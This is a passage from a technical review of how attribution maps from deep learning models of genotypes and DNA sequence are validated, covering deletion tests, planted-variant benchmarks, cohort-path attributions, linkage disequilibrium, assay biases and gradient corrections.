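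Researchers can also use siblings to check a trained network, by testing whether it tends to predict a higher risk for the ill sibling. If it does, the network has learned something beyond ancestry. Some variants on the map could still be mere ancestry markers, because a network that got half its accuracy from such markers could beat chance among siblings with the other half. Checking a single variant requires testing it within families, which takes a very large sample. Even then, a causal variant is hard to distinguish from its neighbours, because siblings inherit their chromosomes in long segments, and those who differ at the causal variant nearly always differ at its neighbours too.

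## Tests in which the right variants are known

Nobody has a complete list of the causal variants for any common disease, so researchers cannot check an attribution map against one. They can instead compare the map with the model's behaviour, which they can measure, or add variants with known effects to the data and see whether the map highlights them.

### Checks against the model

A deletion test ranks a person's variants by attribution score, replaces them one at a time with a reference value, starting with the highest-ranked, and records the model's output after each step. If the ranking is faithful, the output falls quickly, so a smaller area under the output curve is better. An insertion test starts from the reference genotype and restores the person's own values in the same order, so a larger area is better.

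The two-variant network from the section on attribution scores, f = min(x₁, x₂) + 0.3·x₂, illustrates this. The person has one copy of variant 1 and two of variant 2, and the reference has neither. The areas are given as fractions of the person's full score, 1.6.

| Ranking | Output during deletion | Area | Output during insertion | Area |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Variant 1 first (Integrated Gradients) | 1.6, 0.6, 0 | 0.44 | 0, 0, 1.6 | 0.25 |
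| Variant 2 first (Shapley values) | 1.6, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0, 0.6, 1.6 | 0.44 |

The Shapley ranking does better on both tests. But if the reference were two copies of each allele, replacing variant 2 would change nothing, because the person already has two copies. A good result therefore means that the top variants are the ones that change this model's output when replaced with a particular reference value. The shuffling test that Rochefort-Boulanger and colleagues ran on their ancestry networks is the same kind of test.

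Another check is to replace a trained network's weights with random ones and compare the maps before and after. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues did this for all the weights at once, cumulatively layer by layer, and one layer at a time. For a linear model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the slopes are the weights, so new weights must give a new map. Some methods fail this test. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that the maps from guided backpropagation, a variant of saliency for images, hardly depend on the weights. It also describes a companion test that retrains the network on shuffled labels.

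Passing the weight test shows that a map depends on what the network learned, but not that the map is accurate. Whether a method passes can also depend on the data. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the test on images built from several objects, only one of which determined the label, and both guided backpropagation and ordinary saliency passed. With genotypes, part of a map can survive randomisation because methods that multiply the slope by the person's distance from the baseline give common alleles larger average scores than rare ones, even in an untrained network.

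The third common check is stability across random seeds. Reynolds and Pan trained ten networks to predict height, and for each SNP divided the standard deviation of its ten scores by their mean. The median ratio was between 0.38 and 0.46, depending on the method, which they call moderate variability. But this ratio can be low even when the ranking of SNPs is unstable. If every SNP scored 1.0 give or take 0.1 at random in each run, the ratio would be 0.1, but the ranking would be random. A rank correlation between runs avoids this problem.

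A model can pass all three checks without using any causal variant. In the earlier example, the causal variant was missing and two tags shared its effect in a two-to-one ratio. Deleting the larger tag first lowers the output fastest, randomising the weights destroys the map, and every retraining on a large sample gives the same ratio.

### Four hundred planted variants

Reynolds and Pan went further and planted variants in real data. They used about 300,000 UK Biobank participants and adjusted height for age and sex. To the real SNPs they added 400 artificial ones, 100 of each of four types:

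- additive, where each copy has the same effect;
- dominant, where one copy has the same effect as two;
- recessive, where only two copies have an effect;
- epistatic, in 50 pairs where the effect depends on both members.

They trained a network on the enlarged dataset and measured recall, the share of planted variants that reached the top 1% of the attribution ranking. A random ranking would have a recall of 0.01.

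| Type of effect | Saliency | Integrated Gradients | Integrated Gradients, smoothed | GWAS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Additive | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Dominant | 0.99 | 0.39 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| Recessive | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| Epistatic | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.00 |

DeepLIFT and GradientSHAP gave almost the same figures as Integrated Gradients. The smoothed version averages the scores over many copies of the input, each with random noise added.

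The epistatic row is the best argument for using a network. Reynolds and Pan built these pairs so that each variant alone had at most a tiny correlation with height. A GWAS found none of the pairs, while the network found about a fifth.

Unsmoothed Integrated Gradients probably did poorly on dominant variants more because of the baseline than because of genetics. The baseline was the most common genotype at each SNP, and anyone who matches it at a SNP gets a score of zero there. Only 10% to 14% of people carried a given dominant variant, so averaging over everyone shrank its score to roughly an eighth of the slope. Saliency uses only the slope, so it avoids this problem. Smoothing adds noise that makes nearly everyone differ a little from the baseline, which may be why it helped so much.

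Saliency also had the best overall score in this benchmark, but it came last in the shuffling test on the ancestry networks. The two results are compatible because the shuffling test used a separate ranking of SNPs for each person, whereas Reynolds and Pan ranked them once for the whole sample. Neither result shows that saliency is the best or worst method in general.

To estimate precision, the share of top-ranked SNPs that are correct, Reynolds and Pan trained another network on the real SNPs plus an equal number of decoys. They made the decoys by shuffling real genotypes across people, which preserves allele frequencies but breaks the connection with height. They assumed that useless real SNPs reach the top of the ranking as often as decoys do, which gives

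precision = 1 − (decoys in the top group) / (real SNPs in the top group)

The top 1% by saliency contained about 10,800 real SNPs and 900 decoys, a precision of 0.92. The precision for unsmoothed Integrated Gradients was 0.77. In the top 20%, precision fell to 0.36 for saliency and 0.24 for unsmoothed Integrated Gradients.

### What those scores measure

Reynolds and Pan describe the planted variants as causal, but they generated them from the height data. For an additive variant, they computed

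z = ρ × height + √(1 − ρ²) × noise

for each person, with ρ between 0.018 and 0.070 in size, and then converted z into 0, 1 or 2 copies. The other types used versions of the same idea. In these data, then, height determines the variant. Editing a planted variant would not change anyone's height, in the simulation or outside it.

Recall measures whether the network and the attribution method can detect a correlation of a given size. They would detect a marker of ancestry as readily as a cause with the same correlation. Suppose a regional ancestry has a correlation of 0.1 with height, and a marker has a correlation of 0.3 with that ancestry. If that is the only link between the marker and height, their correlation is 0.03. This is well inside the range of the planted variants' correlations, so a network that found those variants should find the marker too.

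The additive variants were also easy to find. The weakest planted variant explained 0.03% of the variation in height, which is a correlation of 0.018. With 240,000 people in the training set, that is almost nine standard errors from zero, and genome-wide significance requires only about 5.5. If the 12,111 SNPs from the large height GWAS accounted for all of a heritability of 0.8, the average one would explain 0.007%. Perfect recall of the additive variants is therefore weak evidence that the method would find a typical real variant.

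More important, the planted variants were not linked to other SNPs. Reynolds and Pan generated each additive variant with its own independent noise, so it was related to real SNPs only through height. Nothing in the data would lead the network to split a planted variant's weight with linked SNPs, as it does around real causal variants.

A related weakness is that the decoys are not associated with height, while a harmless real SNP in LD with a causal one is. Suppose a region contains one causal SNP and nine close correlates, and the network gives weight to all ten. The formula would count all ten as correct, because none of them behaves like a decoy. It would also count markers of ancestry as correct. Reynolds and Pan restricted the sample to white British participants but gave neither the network nor the GWAS any principal components.

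A precision of 0.92 therefore means that about 92% of the top real SNPs carry some information about height, so the map is not mostly noise. Reynolds and Pan acknowledge that their planted variants may not reflect LD and that the decoys do not reproduce the full correlations between SNPs. They suggest knockoffs, artificial variants designed to keep those correlations, as a possible replacement.

### A path through genotypes that people carry

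In *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths*, Niwarthana, Tan and Rajapakse (2026) tested attribution maps on data with real LD. Their network predicts Parkinson's disease from a brain scan and 1,654 SNPs, using data from 157 people with the disease and 60 without. At each SNP, it converts each of the three possible genotypes into a learned list of numbers, called an embedding. The paper begins with a problem this causes for Integrated Gradients, which follows a straight line between two sets of dosages. The line passes through values such as 0.4 copies, for which the network has no embedding and therefore no output.

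Researchers can get round this by drawing the line between the embeddings. The network then returns a value everywhere, but most points on the line still correspond to no person's genotype, and the training data do not constrain the network's behaviour there. The proposed alternative goes from one real genotype to another:

1. Choose a healthy person in the training data as the baseline.
2. Connect each training genotype to its five nearest neighbours, where distance is the number of SNPs at which two people differ.
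3. Find the shortest route through these connections from the baseline to the person whose prediction needs explaining.
4. Average the slopes along each step, as Integrated Gradients does, and add up each variant's contributions.
5. Repeat with other baselines and average the results.

Each step begins where the last one ended, so the scores along each route still add up to the difference between the two predictions. The steps are straight lines between real genotypes, so the path still strays from the data, but not as far.

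The scores can depend on the path's route. In the two-variant network, suppose the path runs from a baseline with no copies to the person with one copy at variant 1 and two at variant 2. If it passes through someone in the cohort with (0, 2), the scores are 1.0 for variant 1 and 0.6 for variant 2. If it passes through someone with (1, 0) instead, the scores are 0 and 1.6. In the haplotype table of the opening section, nobody carries an A without a T, so only the route through (0, 2) would exist. The scores therefore depend on the LD in the cohort as well as on the network. Routing the path through people in the cohort keeps the calculation closer to genotypes the network was trained on, but LD is not evidence about which variant acts on the disease.

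It is also unclear how often the method can use such routes. Niwarthana and colleagues allow only intermediate people who share every genotype that the person and the baseline have in common, so that a variant earns no credit where those two are the same. On average, a person differs from the baseline at 612 of the 1,654 SNPs, so an intermediate would have to match at all the other 1,042. Hardly anyone in a cohort of 217 people should qualify, and when no one does, the method takes a single straight step. This is hard to reconcile with the reported average of 4.1 steps per path, unless that average comes from the network of connections before the restriction.

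### Two rankings from one model

Before comparing the methods, Niwarthana and colleagues checked that the network used more than additive effects. Its area under the ROC curve (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) was 0.732, compared with 0.681 for a version restricted to additive genetic effects and 0.664 for the brain scan alone. The difference between the full network and the additive version was statistically significant (p = 0.014), though each test split contained only about 22 people.

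The slopes varied much more from step to step along the straight path than along the cohort path, with a variance of 0.87 against 0.09. Although both methods satisfy completeness and were applied to the same network, their rankings of the SNPs had a correlation of only 0.41. They shared 38% of their top 100 SNPs, so a researcher testing the top 100 in the laboratory would test mostly different candidates depending on the path.

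The deletion test has two versions because the choice of replacement could favour one method over another. The per-variant version sets each top SNP to its reference value and leaves the others unchanged, which suits methods that treat variants independently. The other version moves the altered genotype to the nearest one in the cohort, which suits the paper's own method. The per-variant version is treated as the main result because it is biased against the paper's own method.

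| Method | Deletion area, per variant (lower is better) | Deletion area, nearest real genotype | Stability across seeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random ranking | 0.71 | 0.70 | – |
| GWAS p-values | 0.66 | 0.63 | – |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| ISM | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.79 |
| Shapley values, averaged over real genotypes | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.74 |
| Cohort path | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.83 |

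Stability here is the average rank correlation between maps from networks trained with different seeds. The cohort path clearly improves on Integrated Gradients, but on the main test it only matches Shapley values, and plain ISM does almost as well. When Niwarthana and colleagues randomised the weights, every method's map fell towards chance, so that test did not distinguish the methods.

The GWAS row shows that removing the SNPs most strongly associated with Parkinson's disease affected the network's output little more than removing SNPs at random. This network, at least, relied mostly on other variants, so a list of the variants it uses would be very different from a list of those associated with the disease.

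### Recovering causal variants among their neighbours

These results don't show whether the top SNPs cause disease. To test that, Niwarthana and colleagues simulated people by drawing pairs of haplotypes from a reference panel of real human genomes, which preserves real LD. They chose 30 variants and generated the disease from them, so in this data the variants do cause the disease. The variants had dominant effects and interacted in pairs in the main simulations, and had purely additive effects in a control.

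The measure of recovery was the area under the precision-recall curve. For each of the 30 causal variants, precision is the share of causal variants among all those ranked at least as high, and the area is roughly the average of these 30 values. A random ranking would score about 0.018, because 30 of the 1,654 variants are causal. Strict scoring accepts only the causal variants, while LD-aware scoring also accepts any variant whose r² with a causal one exceeds 0.8.

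| People | Integrated Gradients, strict | Integrated Gradients, LD-aware | Cohort path, strict | Cohort path, LD-aware |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| 500 | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| 2,000 | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.71 |

All of these are well above chance, so the maps contain information about causal variants under these conditions. With 2,000 people, strict scoring gave 0.48 for ISM and 0.52 for Shapley values averaged over real genotypes, which means standard methods can achieve much of the improvement over Integrated Gradients. In the additive control, the cohort path and Integrated Gradients were nearly equal (0.62 and 0.61). Niwarthana and colleagues had said in advance that a clear advantage in this control would make them suspect their own evaluation.

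The simulation with 200 people is the closest in size to the real study, and even the best method scored only 0.19 on it. On average, about four in five of the variants ranked at or above a causal one were not causal. Niwarthana and colleagues therefore conclude that their rankings for the real patients are weak evidence about individual variants.

The gap between strict and LD-aware scores shows how often a method chose a close neighbour instead of the causal variant. The gap is probably larger in practice, because a common variant in a dense dataset can have dozens of close neighbours. Here, the random ranking's score rose only from 0.02 to 0.03 under LD-aware scoring, which implies at most about one accepted neighbour per causal variant. A method that always chose the neighbour and never the causal variant could still do well on LD-aware scores. That is fair when testing whether a method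 finds the right region, but not whether it finds the cause, so the two scores are most useful together.

### Simulated diseases on Estonian genotypes

Yelmen and colleagues also simulated a disease on real genotypes before they applied their method to schizophrenia. They used the 9,139 people and 290,522 SNPs from the schizophrenia study and made either 100 or 1,000 randomly chosen SNPs causal. Half of the causal SNPs had dominant or recessive effects, half acted through interactions between two or three SNPs, and none had additive effects. There were three noise levels, and at the highest, genetics accounted for a quarter of the variation. For each of the six combinations of noise level and number of causal SNPs, they trained ten networks and combined their attribution maps.

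In most settings, Integrated Gradients had better precision than logistic regression, REGENIE (a standard GWAS program) and DeepCOMBI (an older method in which a network selects SNPs for ordinary testing). But it generally found fewer true signals than logistic regression or DeepCOMBI, and all the methods missed most of the causal SNPs. The network also wasn't especially good at finding interactions, since logistic regression found much the same mix of effect types.

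A signal counted as correct if it lay within 100,000 letters of a causal SNP, or about 20 SNPs on either side. With 1,000 causal SNPs, these windows cover around 13% of all SNPs, so a SNP picked at random would be correct about one time in eight. With 100 causal SNPs, it would be correct about one time in seventy. The windows sensibly allow for LD, but they mean the test measures whether a method finds the right region rather than the causal SNP. Yelmen and colleagues warn that LD can distort counts of true and false positives and make methods difficult to compare.

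To estimate how high a score could rise by chance, they also trained ten more networks on shuffled diagnoses and used those scores to calculate p-values. Shuffling has the same limitation as the decoys of Reynolds and Pan. It removes every connection between genotype and disease, so a small p-value rules out noise, but the variant could still be a tag or an ancestry marker. The approach also failed on a small type 1 diabetes dataset, where the shuffled scores did not follow the expected distribution.

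*A Reproducible and Unified Benchmark of Deep Learning Feature Selection*, by Meng, Sun and colleagues, is more recent and covers a wider range of methods. They simulated traits with 20, 100 or 500 causal variables among 350,000 SNPs, in samples of 1,000 and 5,000 people, and compared attribution methods with networks that learn to select inputs during training. Two of these networks, EAR-FS and GRACES, consistently did best, although GRACES was too slow to run in full on the SNP data. Methods that blank out inputs one at a time were too slow to run on the simulated SNPs. Meng and colleagues conclude that attribution methods are more useful for auditing a model than for choosing variants. This fits what attribution scores measure, which is how inputs affect the model's output.

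### Overlap with known disease loci

Many papers also cite as evidence that the top SNPs on the map lie near variants that earlier GWAS linked to the disease. In the Parkinson's study, the top 100 SNPs from the cohort path included 6 catalogued ones, against 1.7 expected by chance. The top 100 from Integrated Gradients included 3. The study does not present this as proof that the new method works.

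Niwarthana and colleagues do not use overlap with the catalogue of GWAS associations to choose between attribution methods, for two reasons. First, the network learned from associations in the same population that the catalogue describes, so a high overlap might reflect a good model instead of a good attribution method. Second, a GWAS tests for additive effects of single variants, but they were interested in a network that uses interactions, so a method that correctly highlighted interacting variants could score badly. They report the overlap only as a check that the network is not responding to noise.

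Many catalogued SNPs are themselves tags, so an attribution map can agree perfectly with the catalogue and still contain no causal variants.

The result also depends heavily on how overlap is defined. Yelmen and colleagues found seven loci for schizophrenia with their looser threshold and compared them with 1,370 loci from earlier studies. When any LD with a known SNP within 500,000 letters counted as overlap, their results matched six known loci. Requiring an LD above 0.1 left three, and above 0.5 only one. Matches under the loosest rule mean little, because 1,370 regions each about a million letters wide would cover a large part of the genome. The middle rule is more informative. They estimated that a random SNP would pass it only about 5% of the time, so three matches are more than chance would explain. The network had apparently picked up something real about schizophrenia, but this kind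 of evidence can't show more than that.

### What a test of causal recovery needs

A benchmark can only test for mistakes that its data make possible. Earlier sections described three ways for a harmless variant to earn a high score: LD with a causal variant in the data, LD with a causal variant missing from the data, and confounding by ancestry, family or study design. The table shows which of these were present in the tests on genotype models. The simulations by Kelemen and colleagues compared the accuracy of networks, not their attribution maps, but the same design would also suit a comparison of attribution maps.

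| Test | Real LD around the causal variants | Causal variants missing from the inputs | Confounding added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reynolds and Pan | No | No | No |
| Niwarthana and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
| Yelmen and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
| Kelemen and colleagues | Yes | In some simulations | No |

Real linkage disequilibrium (LD) is the easiest feature to include in these tests. Researchers can keep real genotypes, choose some of the existing SNPs as causal and simulate the trait from them, instead of adding new SNPs that aren't in LD with any others.

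Testing how a method handles missing causal variants also requires deleting some of the causal SNPs before training. Scoring is then harder, because no input in those regions is the right answer. A reasonable scheme would reward a method for pointing to the region and penalise it for confidently singling out one SNP. It should also count false interactions between SNPs that tag the deleted variants.

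Additive controls matter for the same reason. On a trait that Kelemen and colleagues built entirely from interactions, nonlinear networks outperformed linear ones by 10.9%. Interactions can't be credited with the whole advantage, because the nonlinear networks had also done better on purely additive traits. After a correction for LD, the advantage on the interacting trait was 9.5%, and Kelemen and colleagues regard only this smaller figure as a measure of real interaction. A cruder method, which discarded SNPs that were correlated or close together, overcorrected, and the nonlinear networks then did worse than the linear ones on an additive trait.

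Confounding is the largest gap. Researchers could fill it by making the simulated trait depend partly on an ancestry component or a place of birth, and putting all the causal variants on half of the chromosomes. High scores on the other half would then be false signals, which researchers could count. Simulated genotyping errors that differ between patients and controls would test for batch effects in the same way. Researchers should apply the same corrections they plan to use on the real data, so that the benchmark also tests whether those corrections work.

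An ordinary GWAS and a fine-mapping method should be run on the same simulated data, because a score such as 0.57 is hard to judge without them. That score is far above chance, but the recovery results of Niwarthana and colleagues include neither comparison, so they don't show whether the network found causal variants that simpler methods would have missed.

Even a benchmark with all these features would depend on its assumptions about the disease. Yelmen and colleagues point out that nobody knows the true mix of additive effects, interactions and environmental influences behind a complex trait, and a method's results can change greatly with that mix. With 2,000 people, Integrated Gradients scored 0.61 when the effects were additive and 0.31 when they were not. Researchers quoting a recovery rate for a real map should therefore simulate several plausible kinds of disease at their own sample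 size and report the range.

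## Models that read DNA sequence: what their maps pick up

Linkage disequilibrium (LD) blurs every map from a genotype model. A typical sequence model's training data contains no differences between people, so the model can't learn from LD. This is the best reason to trust its scores more than a genotype model's. But it does learn from correlations between patterns of letters across the genome, and some of these mislead in much the same way.

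### Training on one reference genome

AlphaGenome, for example, takes in stretches of the human reference genome a million letters long and learns to predict 5,930 sets of laboratory measurements along them (*Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome*). To test the network on unseen DNA, the researchers trained versions of it on three quarters of the genome and held out the rest.

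The reference genome has one letter at each position. In the opening section's haplotype table, an A at one variant always came with a T at another. If the reference has G and C at those positions, the network is trained on only those letters there. Neither position varies, so the two can't be correlated. Anything the network learns about that G comes from other parts of the genome, where similar sequences occur in different surroundings.

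Suppose two variants are in perfect LD. One breaks a GATA site, and the other lies 2,000 letters away in DNA that resembles no binding site. A genotype model receives identical inputs for the two variants, but a sequence model receives a different string of letters for each and would probably predict a large change for the first and almost none for the second. Ancestry, family background and who volunteers for a study also can't create false signals in the usual way, because a sequence model never compares people.

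Rastogi, Reddy and colleagues (2026) tested this advantage in *Fine-tuning sequence-to-expression models on personal genome and transcriptome data*. They used variants associated with gene expression in a type of blood cell line. Fine-mapping had estimated the probability that each variant was causal, and they checked whether models assigned larger effects to variants with a probability above 0.9 than to variants below 0.01 for the same genes. Enformer, an older sequence model, was not trained on these variants and predicts differences between people poorly, but it did better on this test than several linear models trained on how many copies of each variant people carry. A network with Enformer's design that was trained only on data from individual people did worse than nearly all the other models, so Enformer's advantage seems to come from its training on the reference genome and not from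 its architecture.

*An analytical framework for decoding cell type-specific genetic variation of gene regulation* reports a similar result for Huatuo, another sequence-based system. Huatuo distinguished fine-mapped variants from others in the same LD block with an area under the ROC curve of 0.78. Given one variant of each kind, it would rank the wrong one higher about 22% of the time. The correct answers in both tests are also statistical estimates of which variants are causal, not results from editing DNA.

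Training on one reference genome sometimes pairs a measurement with the wrong DNA letter, because the measurements come from cells whose own DNA differs from the reference at some positions. In *Training deep learning models on personalized genomic sequences improves variant effect prediction*, He, Palamuttam and Danko (2025) got better predictions of variant effects by training on the matching personal genomes. A variant's score against the reference also may not hold for everyone. *Genetic background shapes AI-predicted variant effects* scored clinical variants on thousands of human haplotypes and found that the predicted effect often depended on the other variants present.

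### A binding site letter by letter

AP-1, a pair of proteins that activates many genes, binds the seven letters TGAGTCA. The table uses invented numbers for a site that adds 1.0 to the DNA's predicted accessibility. Each letter's score is the average change in that prediction after replacing the letter with each of the three alternatives.

| Letter | T | G | A | G | T | C | A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
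| Average change | −0.7 | −0.9 | −0.8 | −0.4 | −0.8 | −0.9 | −0.7 |

The scores are symmetrical because each of the two proteins recognises TGA. The first three letters are one copy, and the last three, TCA, are TGA on the opposite strand. The G in the middle matters less. Changing it to A or T causes a drop of 0.6, but changing it to C has no effect, since TGACTCA is the same site read from the other strand. The map would still show this G clearly above the background, so researchers assessing a particular variant need the score of that exact substitution.

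The seven scores add up to −5.2, although the whole site contributes only 1.0, because almost any single change breaks the site. *Interpreting cis-regulatory mechanisms from genomic deep neural networks using surrogate models* (Seitz, McCandlish and colleagues, 2024) reports this saturation in a network that predicts accessibility. Almost every combination of two or more changes to an AP-1 site lowered the prediction to near the background level.

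They also compared maps of 50 stretches of the human genome that all contain TGAGTCA. The scores within the site varied from stretch to stretch, and letters on either side often had scores that probably did not reflect biology. Their own method, SQUID, randomly mutates a stretch to make 100,000 versions, runs the network on all of them, and fits a simpler model to the results. In this model each letter has a fixed effect, and a curve converts the total into a prediction, which can level off once the site is broken. For one stretch, the simpler model's predictions had a squared correlation of 0.86 with the network's, against 0.58 for a version without the curve. SQUID's maps were also more consistent across stretches than those from saliency or ISM. Consistency is desirable, but some of the variation may be real, since neighbouring proteins can alter how a protein binds.

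A map can also show a mutation creating a binding site. One of the leukaemia mutations near *TAL1* replaces a C with ACG. In the normal sequence, no single-letter change within 40 letters of that position affected AlphaGenome's prediction of *TAL1* expression. In the mutated sequence, the map showed a binding pattern for the protein MYB, which laboratory work had already found there. A second pattern nearby, whose function is still unknown, resembles the binding sites of the ETS family of proteins. It also affected the prediction, but only in the mutated sequence.

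### Composition and co-occurring patterns

A network can often recognise stretches of DNA where a protein binds without detecting the binding site itself. Suppose those stretches are 65% G or C, and the comparison stretches are 41%. If each stretch is 200 letters long, the combined count of G and C averages 130 in the bound stretches and 82 in the others. If the letters varied independently, a cutoff of 106 would classify over 99.9% of the stretches correctly. A network that learned this rule would give every G and C a small positive score, regardless of position. It would also predict slightly less binding after any G-to-A change, although most such changes would not affect binding.

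Binding patterns that often occur together cause a problem much like LD. If one pattern raises accessibility and another is usually near it, a network with a penalty on its weights will attribute some of the effect to the second pattern, as it does with linked variants. The problem is usually milder than with LD, because binding patterns rarely occur together as consistently as neighbouring variants do, and many places in the genome have one pattern without the other.

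Researchers can also separate the patterns' effects computationally. Nagai and colleagues describe inserting a pattern into many random sequences and averaging the change in the prediction, which removes the influence of the pattern's usual neighbours. But if the network has wrongly learned that the second pattern raises accessibility, it will also predict higher accessibility when that pattern is inserted into random sequences. Nagai and colleagues warn that models trained mainly on observational data tend to learn coarse statistical associations.

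When a map for one protein highlights a pattern that other proteins bind, that pattern sometimes does affect the first protein's binding. *Positional interpretation of cis-regulatory code and nucleosome organization with deep learning models* (McAnany, Weilert and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained to predict where the protein Nanog binds in mouse stem cells. At one well-studied regulatory region, the network relied on three Nanog patterns and also on a pattern for two other proteins, Oct4 and Sox2. Those two can open tightly packed DNA, which Nanog can't do alone, so the Oct4–Sox2 pattern probably helps Nanog to bind. This explanation depends on knowing what the proteins do, because a pattern that merely tends to lie near Nanog sites could look the same on the map.

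### Biases of the assay

Sequence models learn to predict the output of an experiment, including its distortions. ATAC-seq measures accessibility with an enzyme, Tn5, that cuts open DNA more readily at some letters than others. MNase-seq locates nucleosomes, the protein spools that each have about 150 letters of DNA wrapped around them, by using another enzyme to digest the DNA between them. Chung, Dunkel and colleagues (2010) showed in *The Effect of Micrococcal Nuclease Digestion on Nucleosome Positioning Data* that this enzyme's sequence preferences strongly affect the results. They called on researchers to re-examine whether DNA sequence is a major influence on where nucleosomes sit in living cells.

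This kind of false signal is hard to catch because the letter does affect the measurement. Editing the letter would change how often the enzyme cuts there, and therefore the reading, without changing anything in a living cell. Repeating the assay on edited DNA would therefore appear to confirm the map.

McAnany and colleagues developed a method that makes such biases visible. Ordinary maps give each letter one score for the whole predicted profile. Their method, PISA (pairwise influence by sequence attribution), computes a separate score for each pair of positions:

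PISA(i → j) = contribution of input letter i to the predicted signal at position j

The scores are approximate Shapley values, with shuffled copies of the sequence as the baseline. They form a grid of input letters against output positions, which can reveal effects that cancel out in an ordinary map. In fruit fly embryos, for example, repeats of the letters CA produced a dip in accessibility about 50 letters wide, with a raised shoulder on each side. The ordinary map at one of these repeats showed nothing. When the researchers mutated 712 of the repeats in the computer, the dips flattened but the total signal hardly changed.

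Enzyme bias appears on the grid as a narrow band along the diagonal, where i and j are nearly equal, because Tn5's preferences involve letters within about ten positions of the cut. A binding site for Zelda, a protein that opens DNA in the fly embryo, appears instead as a stripe that can cover 800 output positions.

To remove the Tn5 bias, McAnany and colleagues used an existing method. They trained one network on closed DNA, where the data contain the enzyme's preferences but little real accessibility. They then froze it and trained a second network to learn the rest:

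log(measured profile) = log(enzyme bias) + log(biology)

In the combined model, the diagonal band was more prominent than the stripes from three Zelda sites. In the second network alone, only the stripes remained.

For MNase-seq they needed another way to isolate the bias. Each sequenced fragment has two ends, roughly a nucleosome's length apart. A letter that helps to position the nucleosome should affect both ends equally, but a letter that attracts the enzyme affects only the end beside it. For a letter near the left end:

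score for the left end = effect on the nucleosome + effect on the enzyme

score for the right end = effect on the nucleosome

If the scores were 0.5 and 0.1, the enzyme would account for the difference of 0.4. The researchers added up these differences across the yeast genome to create an artificial record of the bias and used it to train a correction like the one for Tn5. The enzyme's signal mostly disappeared from the grid, and the letter-by-letter maps became much less noisy. Patterns known to position nucleosomes, such as the binding sites of the proteins Reb1 and Abf1, then stood out. Two other corrections removed less of the bias.

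The researchers also used the corrected model to design changes to a yeast promoter and tested three of them in living cells. Two of the three moved the nucleosome as predicted, which is encouraging, but the test was small. The subtraction would also miss any bias that affects both ends alike. For instance, if the laboratory procedure copied GC-rich fragments more readily, the model would attribute the extra signal to the nucleosome.

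### Gradients that point away from real sequences

Gradients of sequence models have an extra source of error because of how the models encode DNA. In one-hot encoding, each letter becomes four numbers, one each for A, C, G and T, with a 1 for the letter present and 0 for the rest. The four numbers always add up to 1. A gradient gives the effect of changing each number separately, but the numbers would then no longer add up to 1 and the input would not be a DNA sequence.

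*Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics* (Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo, 2023) points out that the data do not constrain this part of the gradient. Suppose we add the term c × (A + C + G + T − 1) to a network's output, where A, C, G and T are the inputs at one position. The predictions stay the same because the bracket is zero for every real sequence, but each of the four slopes at that position shifts by c. The table shows three such networks at a position where the letter is A.

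| Added term | Slope for A | C | G | T | Mean slope | Gradient × input |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.5 | −0.3 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| c = 0.8 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| c = −0.5 | 0 | −0.8 | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.5 | 0 |

The A looks important in one network, very important in another and irrelevant in the last, although all three make identical predictions for any DNA sequence. The correction is to subtract the mean of the four slopes at each position:

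corrected slope = slope − mean of the four slopes

This correction makes all three rows identical to the top one. ISM doesn't need the correction because it only compares real sequences. If the network is roughly linear, changing A to C changes the prediction by the slope for C minus the slope for A, which is −0.8 in every row.

The unconstrained part is often large. The angle between the gradient and the set of valid inputs is 0° in the top row, about 69° in the middle and about 59° in the bottom. In networks trained on artificial sequences, Majdandzic and colleagues found angles above 60° at about 5–15% of positions and above 30° at 20–40%. They found similar percentages in networks trained on real protein-binding data. In the artificial sequences, where they knew the location of every planted pattern, the correction consistently improved the maps from saliency, Integrated Gradients and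 two related methods.

They recommend always applying the correction, which seems right because it takes one line of code. They also say it removes only this source of noise. A network that relies on GC content or an enzyme's preferences will still rely on them, and the corrected map will show this more clearly.

### An audit against annotated binding sites

*Position* surveyed how researchers validate attribution maps and tested the maps on five proteins. CTCF and MAX were meant to be easy because they bind long patterns with a strong signal. SP1 binds GC-rich DNA, TBP binds AT-rich promoters, and GATA1 binds a pattern of only about six letters. The researchers adapted three large pretrained networks (DNABERT-2, HyenaDNA and Nucleotide Transformer v3) to recognise bound sequences, and held out chromosome 9 for testing. They made maps with DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients, ISM, LIME and the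 categorical Jacobian. LIME fits a linear model to the network's responses to altered copies of a sequence, and the categorical Jacobian measures how changing one letter affects the network's predictions at other positions.

The methods often disagreed. Averaged over all the models and proteins, the highest rank correlation between any two methods was 0.373, for ISM and LIME, and the lowest was −0.021, for Integrated Gradients and the categorical Jacobian. These figures probably exaggerate how much the methods disagree about the important letters in a sequence, because most letters have little effect and a rank correlation gives their ordering as much weight as the ordering of the important ones.

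A second comparison used only each method's top 20 positions. It scored each pair of methods by dividing the number of positions on both lists by the number on at least one. DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients had the highest score of any pair, 0.494. Two lists of 20 that share 13 positions would score 13/27, or 0.48, so this pair typically agreed on about two thirds of its top positions, although *Position* takes the score to mean that methods agree on fewer than half of the most important positions.

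To measure overlap with real binding sites, the researchers took each site's location from UniBind, a database of sites where proteins bind DNA. They then found the window as long as the site with the highest total score on the map, and calculated how much of the site it covered. The table gives the results for Nucleotide Transformer v3. The share of sequences with an annotated site is calculated from the counts in *Position*.

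| Protein | Accuracy of the network | Sequences with an annotated site | Typical overlap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CTCF | 95.0% | 41% | Above 0.5 |
| GATA1 | 94.1% | 35% | 0.2–0.4 for most methods |
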